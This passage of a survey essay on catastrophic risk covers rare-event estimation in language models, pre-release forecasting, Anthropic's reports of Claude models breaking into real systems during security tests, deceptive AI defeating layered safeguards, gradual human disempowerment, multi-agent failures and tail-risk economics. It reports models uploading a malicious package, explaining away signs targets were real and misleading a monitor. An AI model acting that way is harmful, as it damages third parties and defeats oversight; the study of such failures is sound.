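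*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same small models. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs, which is the most dangerous error if the output is a catastrophe. The recombination method tended to estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be divided into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. This method was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the recombination method did better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily.

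The Alignment Research Center's latest work, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), replaces sampling with calculation and needs much less computing power for the same accuracy. So far the method applies to simple, untrained networks. A takeover would also involve a long series of actions by a very large trained model, which is much harder to analyse than one token from a four-layer model.

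### Forecasts for models in public use

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere have tried extrapolation on larger models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that each of a few hundred queries would produce a bad response, then used the ten highest chances to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set of queries.

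They found that −ln p falls roughly as a power of n, where p is the chance for the worst of n queries. For example, if p is 0.03% for 100 queries and 0.25% for 1,000, −ln p falls by a quarter, from about 8 to 6. It should fall by another quarter each time n grows tenfold, so p would be about 1.1% for 10,000 queries and 3.4% for 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten. They also gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of what a model would do with real power. The researchers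 also assumed that future queries would resemble those in the test.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of samples needed for the individual estimates in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They could estimate the chance of a harmful response with 500 samples when that chance was around one in 10,000, while brute-force sampling needed 10 to 20 times as many.

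The closest comparison with real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. They forecast how often the newer model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then checked the forecasts after its release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

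Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But for the newest model, GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming nothing would change. The worst forecast was for a fault in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

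A model might behave differently when it recognises a test, so an important advantage of the simulation is that it is harder to recognise as one. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary safety and ability tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

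Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at all is about 10%. They suggest choosing conversations in which trouble is more likely, but old conversations may never reveal a danger that depends on a new ability.

### Warnings from models that broke into real systems

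In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. In each test, a model was asked to find hidden information on a simulated target and told that it had no internet access, but the test system was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the security safeguards it applies to public versions.

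In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, but it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the test prevented it from stopping.

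Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It found no attempt to hide evidence, and no model pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. These incidents don't fit neatly into Shah's division between foolish mistakes and deliberate catastrophe, because competent models did real harm while trying to complete an exercise.

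The incidents have already been useful as warnings. Anthropic added similar situations to its pre-release tests and introduced monitors that can block such actions as they happen. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This improvement is uncertain because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

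But Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults, and its checks before release still did not reveal that they could be this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether the target was real and also had no permitted solution. This is an example of Wentworth's point about not knowing what to look for.

People were also slow to find and understand the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared in July, after a search of about 141,000 test records had missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January. At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, partly because it believed what the models had written about being in a simulation. Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of the automated monitors that Anthropic later tested on the incident.

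Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, or about one in 69 million records. But in the situation that triggered the worst incident, Mythos 5 misbehaved about 80% of the time. A behaviour can be extremely rare across all uses of a model and still be what the model usually does in one situation.

A model can also misuse internet access that it was given intentionally. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during a different test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately connected it to the internet.

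Developers can learn a lot about recklessness from bounded incidents like these. The incidents are less useful as preparation for takeover by a deceptive AI, because such an AI would try to avoid leaving the kind of readable record these models left.

### What an adversary adds to safety engineering

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) compares alignment with aviation and nuclear power. In all three fields, engineers have to show that certain failures are acceptably rare, not just that average performance is good. Nuclear regulators also require several layers of protection and regular checks of the assumptions behind a safety case. Navaie thinks alignment should adopt all of these requirements.

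Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie uses this target only as an analogy, because AI developers have no comparable accident statistics or complete list of failures, and their systems keep changing. The general principle is that evidence for safety should be stronger when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse. In a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none whose central claim had been independently verified. Ord and colleagues recommended independent checks of this kind for arguments about particle colliders.

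Alignment researchers also have to deal with a possible adversary, a problem that Navaie says other safety engineers largely avoid. An advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during tests, so passing a test could be a sign of deception, but only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. Suppose 10% of models are deceptive and 90% of honest models pass. If half the deceptive models pass, a pass lowers the probability that a model is deceptive from 10% to about 6%. If 99% of them pass, it raises the probability to about 11%.

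An adversary also undermines the case for adding layers of protection. A tsunami can disable several layers at once, but a deceptive AI could also wait to attack one layer until the others are weak. Developers therefore can't simply multiply the failure rates of their safeguards to find the chance that all of them fail.

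## Gradual loss of human control to AI: many limited failures that add up

People could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize it. They could hand over tasks in small steps to AI systems that follow their instructions, until people had little say in what happened. If this can end in a permanent loss of control, Wentworth was wrong to say that existential risk depends on the size of individual rare events, and getting through the first critical try would not be enough to prevent it.

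### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An accumulative risk builds up through many less severe disruptions, which weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh finds the decisive view in most earlier work, including that of Toby Ord, who described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

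On the decisive path, problems from a single source spread quickly to almost every part of society. The accumulative path instead begins with local problems caused by many AI systems, and problems in one area worsen those in others. Institutions recover from the early disruptions, but each disruption leaves them a little less able to cope with the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers can get into important networks through household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that have lost the public's trust can't organise a response. Regional conflicts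 grow into larger wars.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild, so the scenario is more convincing as a route to a global disaster than to a permanent one.

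### A weaker system and an ordinary shock

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (Philosophy of AI), Kate Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failure was bad enough to make regulators tighten the rules. The system looked sound until reserves had fallen so far that a shock could bring down many tightly coupled banks at once.

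A simple model shows why the early years would give so little warning. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of reserves and suffers one shock a year, with shock sizes following a light-tailed exponential distribution that averages 10 units. The society collapses if a shock is larger than its reserves, and otherwise recovers fully. With 100 units, the chance of collapse is about one in 22,000 a year.

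Now suppose the reserves shrink by 2 units a year while the shocks get no worse. The chance of collapse over the first 25 years is about 3%, so the society will probably have no collapses on record at that point. Over the next 15 years, the chance is about 45%. By the fortieth year, a shock of 22 units is enough to cause collapse, and one at least that large comes about once every nine years.

The final collapse in this model is still a single event, and it accounts for nearly all the loss. In that sense, Kasirzadeh's scenario fits Wentworth's description. But preventing the shock that triggers it would achieve little, because another would soon follow. Rebuilding the reserves would protect the society against all of them.

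### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no trigger. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people to function. Companies need workers, who then have money to spend as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

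AI could remove this dependence in several steps:

1. Companies that replace people with cheaper and faster AI systems outcompete those that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states.
2. Workers lose income and can no longer gain much by striking. Governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages.
3. Governments then have less reason to keep citizens educated, prosperous or represented. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.
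4. Changes in one institution weaken the others. A company that profits from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising that make further automation easier.
5. People eventually lose any real ability to command resources or influence events.

In a milder version of gradual loss of control, people live comfortably but have little influence. In a more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider even the milder version an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards the future they want.

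Some remedies could make people more dependent. If AI takes most jobs, a government could support everyone with regular payments. But citizens would then rely on income from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Rentier states are evidence that governments respond less to citizens they need less. But these states still need people to run their police forces and armies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen a society whose institutions could do without human participation, so the last steps of the argument are an extrapolation.

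It is also unclear who would be in control. If every AI system still obeys its owner, the owners have power even if most people don't. This concentration of power would be dangerous, but some humans could still choose to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may work too quickly and on too large a scale for even their owners to supervise.

### Could people notice in time and turn back?

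Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that handing authority to AI becomes an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. People may avoid that loss if they keep the right to make decisions, alternatives to the AI systems they use, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

A gradual process gives people many chances to correct it, so Bostrom's objection to trial and error doesn't apply at the start. But people would correct it by voting, striking, spending or protesting, and the process weakens these powers. They would have to act before the powers stopped working, and nobody knows when that would be.

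Early signs could also be misleading. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as AI takes over more work, then collapse before automation is complete. Voters who judged the change by their pay would have no reason to object until late in the process.

Even a cautious government might approve every step, much as a regulator might accept each promise to contain mirror bacteria. Vredenburgh points out that the precautionary principle seems to allow one more AI system, which adds very little risk and may bring large benefits, but might require stopping if people applied it to all such decisions at once. If each of 100 approvals transfers to AI 2% of the decisions that people still make, people end up making about 13% of the decisions they made at the start.

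In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both leave out the forces that would slow such a decline. In their scenarios, feedback only makes matters worse and people hardly resist. But English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also have different laws and labour protections, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge and sometimes reverse.

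This makes a smooth, worldwide loss of human control much less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people would regain control. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues think that police with advanced AI might be able to predict and stop protests. Resistance would be most likely to work early, when the harm was least obvious.

### Is AI a normal technology?

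In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transform society over decades while people remain in control of them. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan divides this process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models; companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor; early users try them; and organisations and habits eventually adapt. A model that does well on tests may still be far from a useful product.

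On this view, institutions will have time to find and fix harms, as they did with earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments try to reduce uncertainty about AI and make resilience their main defence against catastrophic risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the cause.

Critics have since replied that AI is different. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its popularity, but it isn't evidence against the essay's argument.

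The speed of adoption is a better test. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that a single AI coding tool, Claude Code, will write more than 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. That pace is far faster than the decades-long adoption Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although programmers can adopt AI more easily than hospitals or courts can.

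Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to work the machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be able to do much of that work too. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it doesn't rule out a gradual loss of control. Extra decades would give people more time to correct mistakes, but also to become dependent on AI. Resilience helps only if institutions still have both the power and a reason to protect people.

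### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Recent experiments have tested whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

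The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target. There were 28 cases among the 100 test patients, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran most set-ups about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points and 1 point for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's performance on one task was therefore a poor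 guide to its performance on another.

Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. The programmers concentrated on their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, or to fix it when they found it would harm patients. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

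Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy for the sepsis program combined a written safety document with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. Together they raised the teams' score by 32 points.

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that worked for different users but shared a resource. They compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. The table gives three of their results for Claude Opus 5 when the separate agents could message each other.

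| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Testing machines before a software release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Full clinic calendar, with patients' details spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

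In the computing task, larger groups left more of the work undone. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but 10% did in groups of 16. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's agents failed to book an urgent patient whose details came in over several calls, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information wasn't always the problem. Clearer instructions raised the agents' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent without them.

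Agents can also produce a poor result as a group when each responds sensibly to the evidence. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services without seeing each other's choices. One service could complete six jobs and the other could complete two. If all nine agents learned that the larger service was working and chose it, they completed six jobs, although they could have completed eight by splitting up.

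These studies show that testing agents separately can miss a failure of the group, and that a group can have the information it needs and still not act on it. They provide little evidence about whether society will lose control to AI. The agents worked on artificial tasks, and the researchers could change the rules and start again. No agent gained power over the people who might correct it, which is the crucial step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A single agent's success is also hard to apply to society, because putting one AI in charge of everything would make people more dependent on it.

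### Measuring dependence and limiting it

A regulator can certify that an AI system is accurate and follows instructions, but every system in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario could pass such a test. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that, because no single agent or event causes a gradual loss of control, preventing it depends in large part on managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

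Someone therefore has to track how these failures add up. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital, along with the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. They would also measure how much popular culture AI produces and how complicated laws become. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators who each monitor one sector and share what they find, and would keep centralised controls for the most advanced AI systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests looking for trends in military AI, where commanders might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority.

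We can't tell from trends alone how close a system is to collapse. Vredenburgh recommends something like the stress tests that central banks have used since the 2008 crisis to estimate whether banks could survive a sudden shock. A hospital could run a comparable test by switching off its AI systems for a day and checking whether the staff could still treat patients safely. Such tests would also help preserve the ability to go back to working without AI, because a hospital that wanted to pass would have to pay to keep its staff trained in skills they seldom used, just as a bank gives up profit to hold reserves.

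Governments could also limit dependence on AI directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them. Countries would also have to adopt the limits together. Otherwise, the strongest economies could be those where people have the least influence.

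## How decision rules change when a loss is permanent

Limiting people's dependence on AI would cost money and slow growth, so governments have to decide how much to sacrifice for added safety. Economists usually answer such questions with cost-benefit analysis, in which they multiply each possible loss by its probability and compare the sum with the cost of prevention. This method can handle disasters that are merely rare and enormous, such as asteroid impacts, but some economists and philosophers argue that it fails when a loss could be unlimited or permanent.

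### Asteroids: a rare disaster that surveys can measure

Astronomers usually estimate that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. Suppose such an impact would kill a billion people, mostly because dust in the atmosphere ruined harvests. The average is then 2,000 deaths a year, though the number in nearly every year is zero. If astronomers find 95% of these asteroids and calculate that none of those they found will hit, the expected toll falls to 100 a year.

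The survey lowers the expected toll without moving any asteroids. Astronomers can calculate most orbits many decades ahead, so the average of 2,000 mostly reflected their ignorance of what was out there. If they found an asteroid on course for the Earth, the expected toll would rise sharply, and people would have to deflect it.

The real survey has reached almost exactly the 95% in this example. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids larger than a kilometre and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered. Congress had told NASA to find 90% of them by 2008, and the agency was close by 2009, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). Also in 2009, astronomers discovered an object two to three kilometres wide orbiting the sun backwards, which showed that large ones could still be missing.

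The search for smaller asteroids is much less complete. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of those larger than 140 metres, which could destroy a city. By August 2025 NASA had found 11,373 and estimated that 14,000 were left to find. In an older account, NASA said it was finding about 500 a year, mostly with telescopes on the ground. At that rate, reaching 90% would take more than 20 years. NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope designed for this search, should find more than two-thirds of these asteroids. Inside Outer Space reports that a congressman said at a hearing that the telescope would launch by 2028.

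Deflection has made less progress. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its path, but no such spacecraft is ready for use in an emergency, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Economists compare the benefit of a survey with its cost by using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) gives a very rough American figure of $10M. At that value, avoiding 1,900 expected deaths a year is worth $19bn a year. Even at a tenth of that value, which may be closer to what people in poorer countries could pay, it is worth $1.9bn a year.

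An asteroid ten kilometres wide could kill everyone, but one arrives only about once in 100 million years. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 80 expected deaths a year, far fewer than the 2,000 from smaller asteroids. A government that counts only present lives would give this risk a low priority. It would rank the risk higher only if it also counted something else, such as the generations who would never be born.

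### How an expected loss becomes infinite

Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, but nobody can count past climate catastrophes caused by industry. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when people have to estimate the odds of an extreme loss from limited evidence. He called the result the dismal theorem. It rests on four assumptions:

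1. *An extra dollar is worth more to poorer people.* In Weitzman's main example, its value is C^-η, where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their consumption.
2. *Nobody knows how widely outcomes are spread.* Future consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a curve whose centre people know but whose width they don't.
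3. *People have limited evidence about the spread.* They have a finite number of observations, and their initial beliefs give very wide spreads a probability that falls only as a power law.
4. *No known limit applies to the loss.* Consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose losses follow a bell curve. If people knew the curve's width, extreme losses would be so unlikely that they would add little to the average loss. Since people don't know the width, they have to average over every width the evidence allows, including very large ones. The resulting curve has power-law tails. More evidence makes the tails thinner, but they always remain power laws.

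Weitzman then calculated how much consumption people should give up now to be sure of one extra unit in the future. This amount is the average of C^-η, adjusted for time. The table shows why the average has no limit. It assumes that η is 2 and that the probability density, set to 1 for a fall to one-tenth of today's consumption, falls as the tenth power of the loss, measured in factors of ten.

| Consumption falls to | Relative probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
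|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 1,024 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 59,049 | 1 million | 17 |
| 1/10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 95 |
| 1/100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 billion | 1,024 |
| 1/10,000,000,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 10^20 | 10 billion |

Each further tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the value of a dollar by 100, while the probability shrinks by a smaller and smaller factor. The value times the probability falls at first but then rises forever, so the average value of a dollar is infinite. An analyst who stopped at a 99% loss would see only the fall, and might think that worse cases hardly mattered. With a bell curve of known width, the probability would eventually fall faster than the value rises.

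Taken literally, this means society should spend nearly everything it has to reduce the risk, though Weitzman didn't recommend that. In the formal theorem, he sets a minimum level of consumption that depends on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. The expected value of the extra unit is then finite, but it grows without limit as the amount people would pay increases.

Weitzman thought climate change might meet these conditions. He used 22 published studies to guess that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". Scientists have since become more confident that the most extreme values are unlikely. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely warm the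 world by between 2°C and 5°C, although this range excludes some of the slow processes that Weitzman had added.

### Does a ceiling on the loss solve the problem?

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem depends on an unrealistic view of human choices. If an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting is one in 10^1,000,000. He pointed out that societies in fact accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive.

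*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) proposes limiting the value of an extra dollar. The limit could be very high, perhaps a multiple of the value of a statistical life, but it would make the average value of that dollar finite. The paper compares two probability curves for warming by the end of the century, one with a thin tail and one with a power-law tail. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The paper assumes that T degrees of warming reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level, so 10°C would destroy 91% of it. This damage is deliberately set far higher than most economists assume.

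The table applies Pindyck's formulas with η set to 2. For each limit, it gives the average value of an extra dollar relative to its value without warming.

| An extra dollar stops gaining value at | Thin tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C of warming | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| No limit | 13.0 | infinite |

At the lowest limit, the thin-tailed curve gives the higher value because it puts more probability on moderate warming. So Pindyck is right that a power law doesn't always justify more spending. But the limit largely determines the value when the tail follows a power law, and hardly matters when the tail is thin. The fire insurer with the heavier-tailed claims had the same difficulty with the ceiling on those claims.

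Replying to his critics in 2011, Weitzman called infinity "a side show" and said the real trouble was that the results depend on details nobody can check. In one of his examples, there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If avoiding it is worth 1,000 times annual consumption per person, people should give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. The figure falls to 33% at 100 times, which is roughly the value of a statistical life, and to 5% at ten times. Economists have no good way to measure what civilisation as a whole is worth, so they can't say which of these figures to use.

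In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) also argued that Nordhaus's objection applies to Nordhaus's own climate model, which uses the same kind of utility function. If that function gives absurd results for extreme losses, the model's conclusions also depend on an assumption that fails for the losses that matter most.

Nordhaus also tried to use evidence to put a bound on the possible loss. From 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data, he calculated that doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by at most about 12°C. Weitzman answered that the damage from that much warming would still be almost unlimited for practical purposes.

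Nordhaus also looked at economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls in output followed a power law with an exponent of about 4, or about 2.4 for the very largest. He calculated that an exponent of 3 would make the expected loss infinite only if people's aversion to risk, η, was at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. This is useful evidence about wars and commodity crashes, but none of these collapses affected every country at once, so the countries that suffered them could still trade with the rest of the world and receive its help.

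Later studies found that some limits matter much more than others. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, describe a calculation by Costello and colleagues in which people would pay 3% to 5% of consumption to remove all climate damage, whether the upper limit on warming was 20°C or 50°C. The answer was stable partly because Costello and colleagues assumed that 11°C of warming would reduce output by only 20%. Newbold and Daigneault instead set a minimum level of consumption. They found that people should pay 10% of their consumption each year to prevent all warming if the minimum is 0.5% of today's level, and 99% if it is one ten-millionth of today's level.

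Governments may not need to know exactly how much removing the risk is worth. Conte and Kelly note that in Nordhaus's model, eliminating carbon emissions would cost 7.4% of world output. If removing the risk is worth at least that much, the best policy is to stop emissions, whether the true value is 10% or 99%. The exact value still matters for dangers that would cost far more to remove, because removal could be worthwhile at 99% but not at 10%.

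### Could people wait and correct the mistake?

Nordhaus and others argued that people don't have to decide everything now. If the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive, people will notice the rapid warming and cut emissions faster. This would apply iterative improvement to the whole planet and make the worst outcomes much less likely.

Weitzman doubted that cutting emissions later would work in time, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long and people can't quickly remove what they have already added. Before industrialisation, its concentration was 280 parts per million. If it rose to 800 and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after 1,000 years.

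Conte and Kelly review studies with more hopeful results about learning. In a model by Kelly and Tan, a few decades of observation rule out much of the dangerous tail, and the government adjusts its policy in time. In a related model by Hwang and colleagues, people learn more slowly but can still change course. Both models assume the government acts on what it learns. They also show that the case for heavy early spending depends on whether people learn enough before irreversible damage occurs, as well as on the shape of a probability curve.

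Weitzman listed other dangers that might meet the theorem's conditions, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. The theorem would justify spending nearly all of society's income on each, which is impossible, so he ranked them instead by how much people already know about them. He thought a climate catastrophe within two centuries was thousands of times more likely than a large asteroid impact. He was less worried than Taleb and colleagues about genetically modified crops, because evolution has already tested countless combinations of genes.

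### Can a system ever be reliable enough?

Weitzman's infinity comes from the value of a dollar to people who have almost nothing left. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) offer a different reason to treat existential risk as special, the length of the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. In general, the number of nines is −log10(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. For most systems, they write, people can accept the remaining risk once reliability is high enough. They see a "qualitative distinction" in the case of existential risks, which are permanent and "cannot be tolerated even once", so engineers should keep adding nines.

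Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, is worth having. They assume the chance of catastrophe is the same every century, so the average time until one happens is 1 divided by that chance. If the risk is 10% per century, civilisation lasts ten centuries on average. Each extra nine divides the risk by ten and makes civilisation last ten times longer, so they conclude that returns don't diminish steeply.

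But civilisation faces more than one risk. The table adds a separate risk of 1% per century that the engineers can't change.

| Risk that the engineers can reduce, per century | Average survival with no other risk | Average survival with the separate 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 centuries | 9 centuries |
| 1% | 100 centuries | 50 centuries |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 91 centuries |
| 0.01% | 10,000 centuries | 99 centuries |

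With the separate risk included, the first extra nine multiplies civilisation's average lifespan by 5.5, the second by 1.8 and the third by less than 1.1. The first two each add 41 centuries, but the third adds only eight, and no number of further nines could take the average past 100. Returns therefore diminish once the engineers' own risk is smaller than the separate one. When their own risk is 0.1%, they would do far more good by helping to cut the separate risk to 0.1% as well, which would raise the average from 91 centuries to 500.

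Discounting the future has the same effect as adding a risk. If people give each year 1% less weight than the one before, cutting the risk from 10% per century to 1% adds the equivalent of about eight present-day years to the expected future, and cutting it further to 0.1% adds less than one more. The second cut is also worth much less if people care only about surviving this century. The first cut raises their chance of survival by nine percentage points and the second by 0.9, as with any ordinary hazard. The special value of each further tenfold cut in risk therefore depends on how much weight people give to distant generations.

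Some probability of a loss can be acceptable even if the loss would be permanent. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that no real system can reach zero risk. But they also write that an existential risk is "limitlessly great", because they divide risk by people's ability to recover, which is zero for an existential catastrophe. Treating the risk as infinite makes it impossible to compare a small risk of extinction with a large one, as does the infinite harm in Taleb and colleagues' argument.

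### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

The calculation of ever longer survival also assumes that each cut in risk lasts forever. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much the result changes if people can reduce risk only in their own century.

Suppose each century has the same existential risk r, and each century that civilisation survives is worth v. If civilisation survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r, so the expected gain is f × r × v/r, or f × v.

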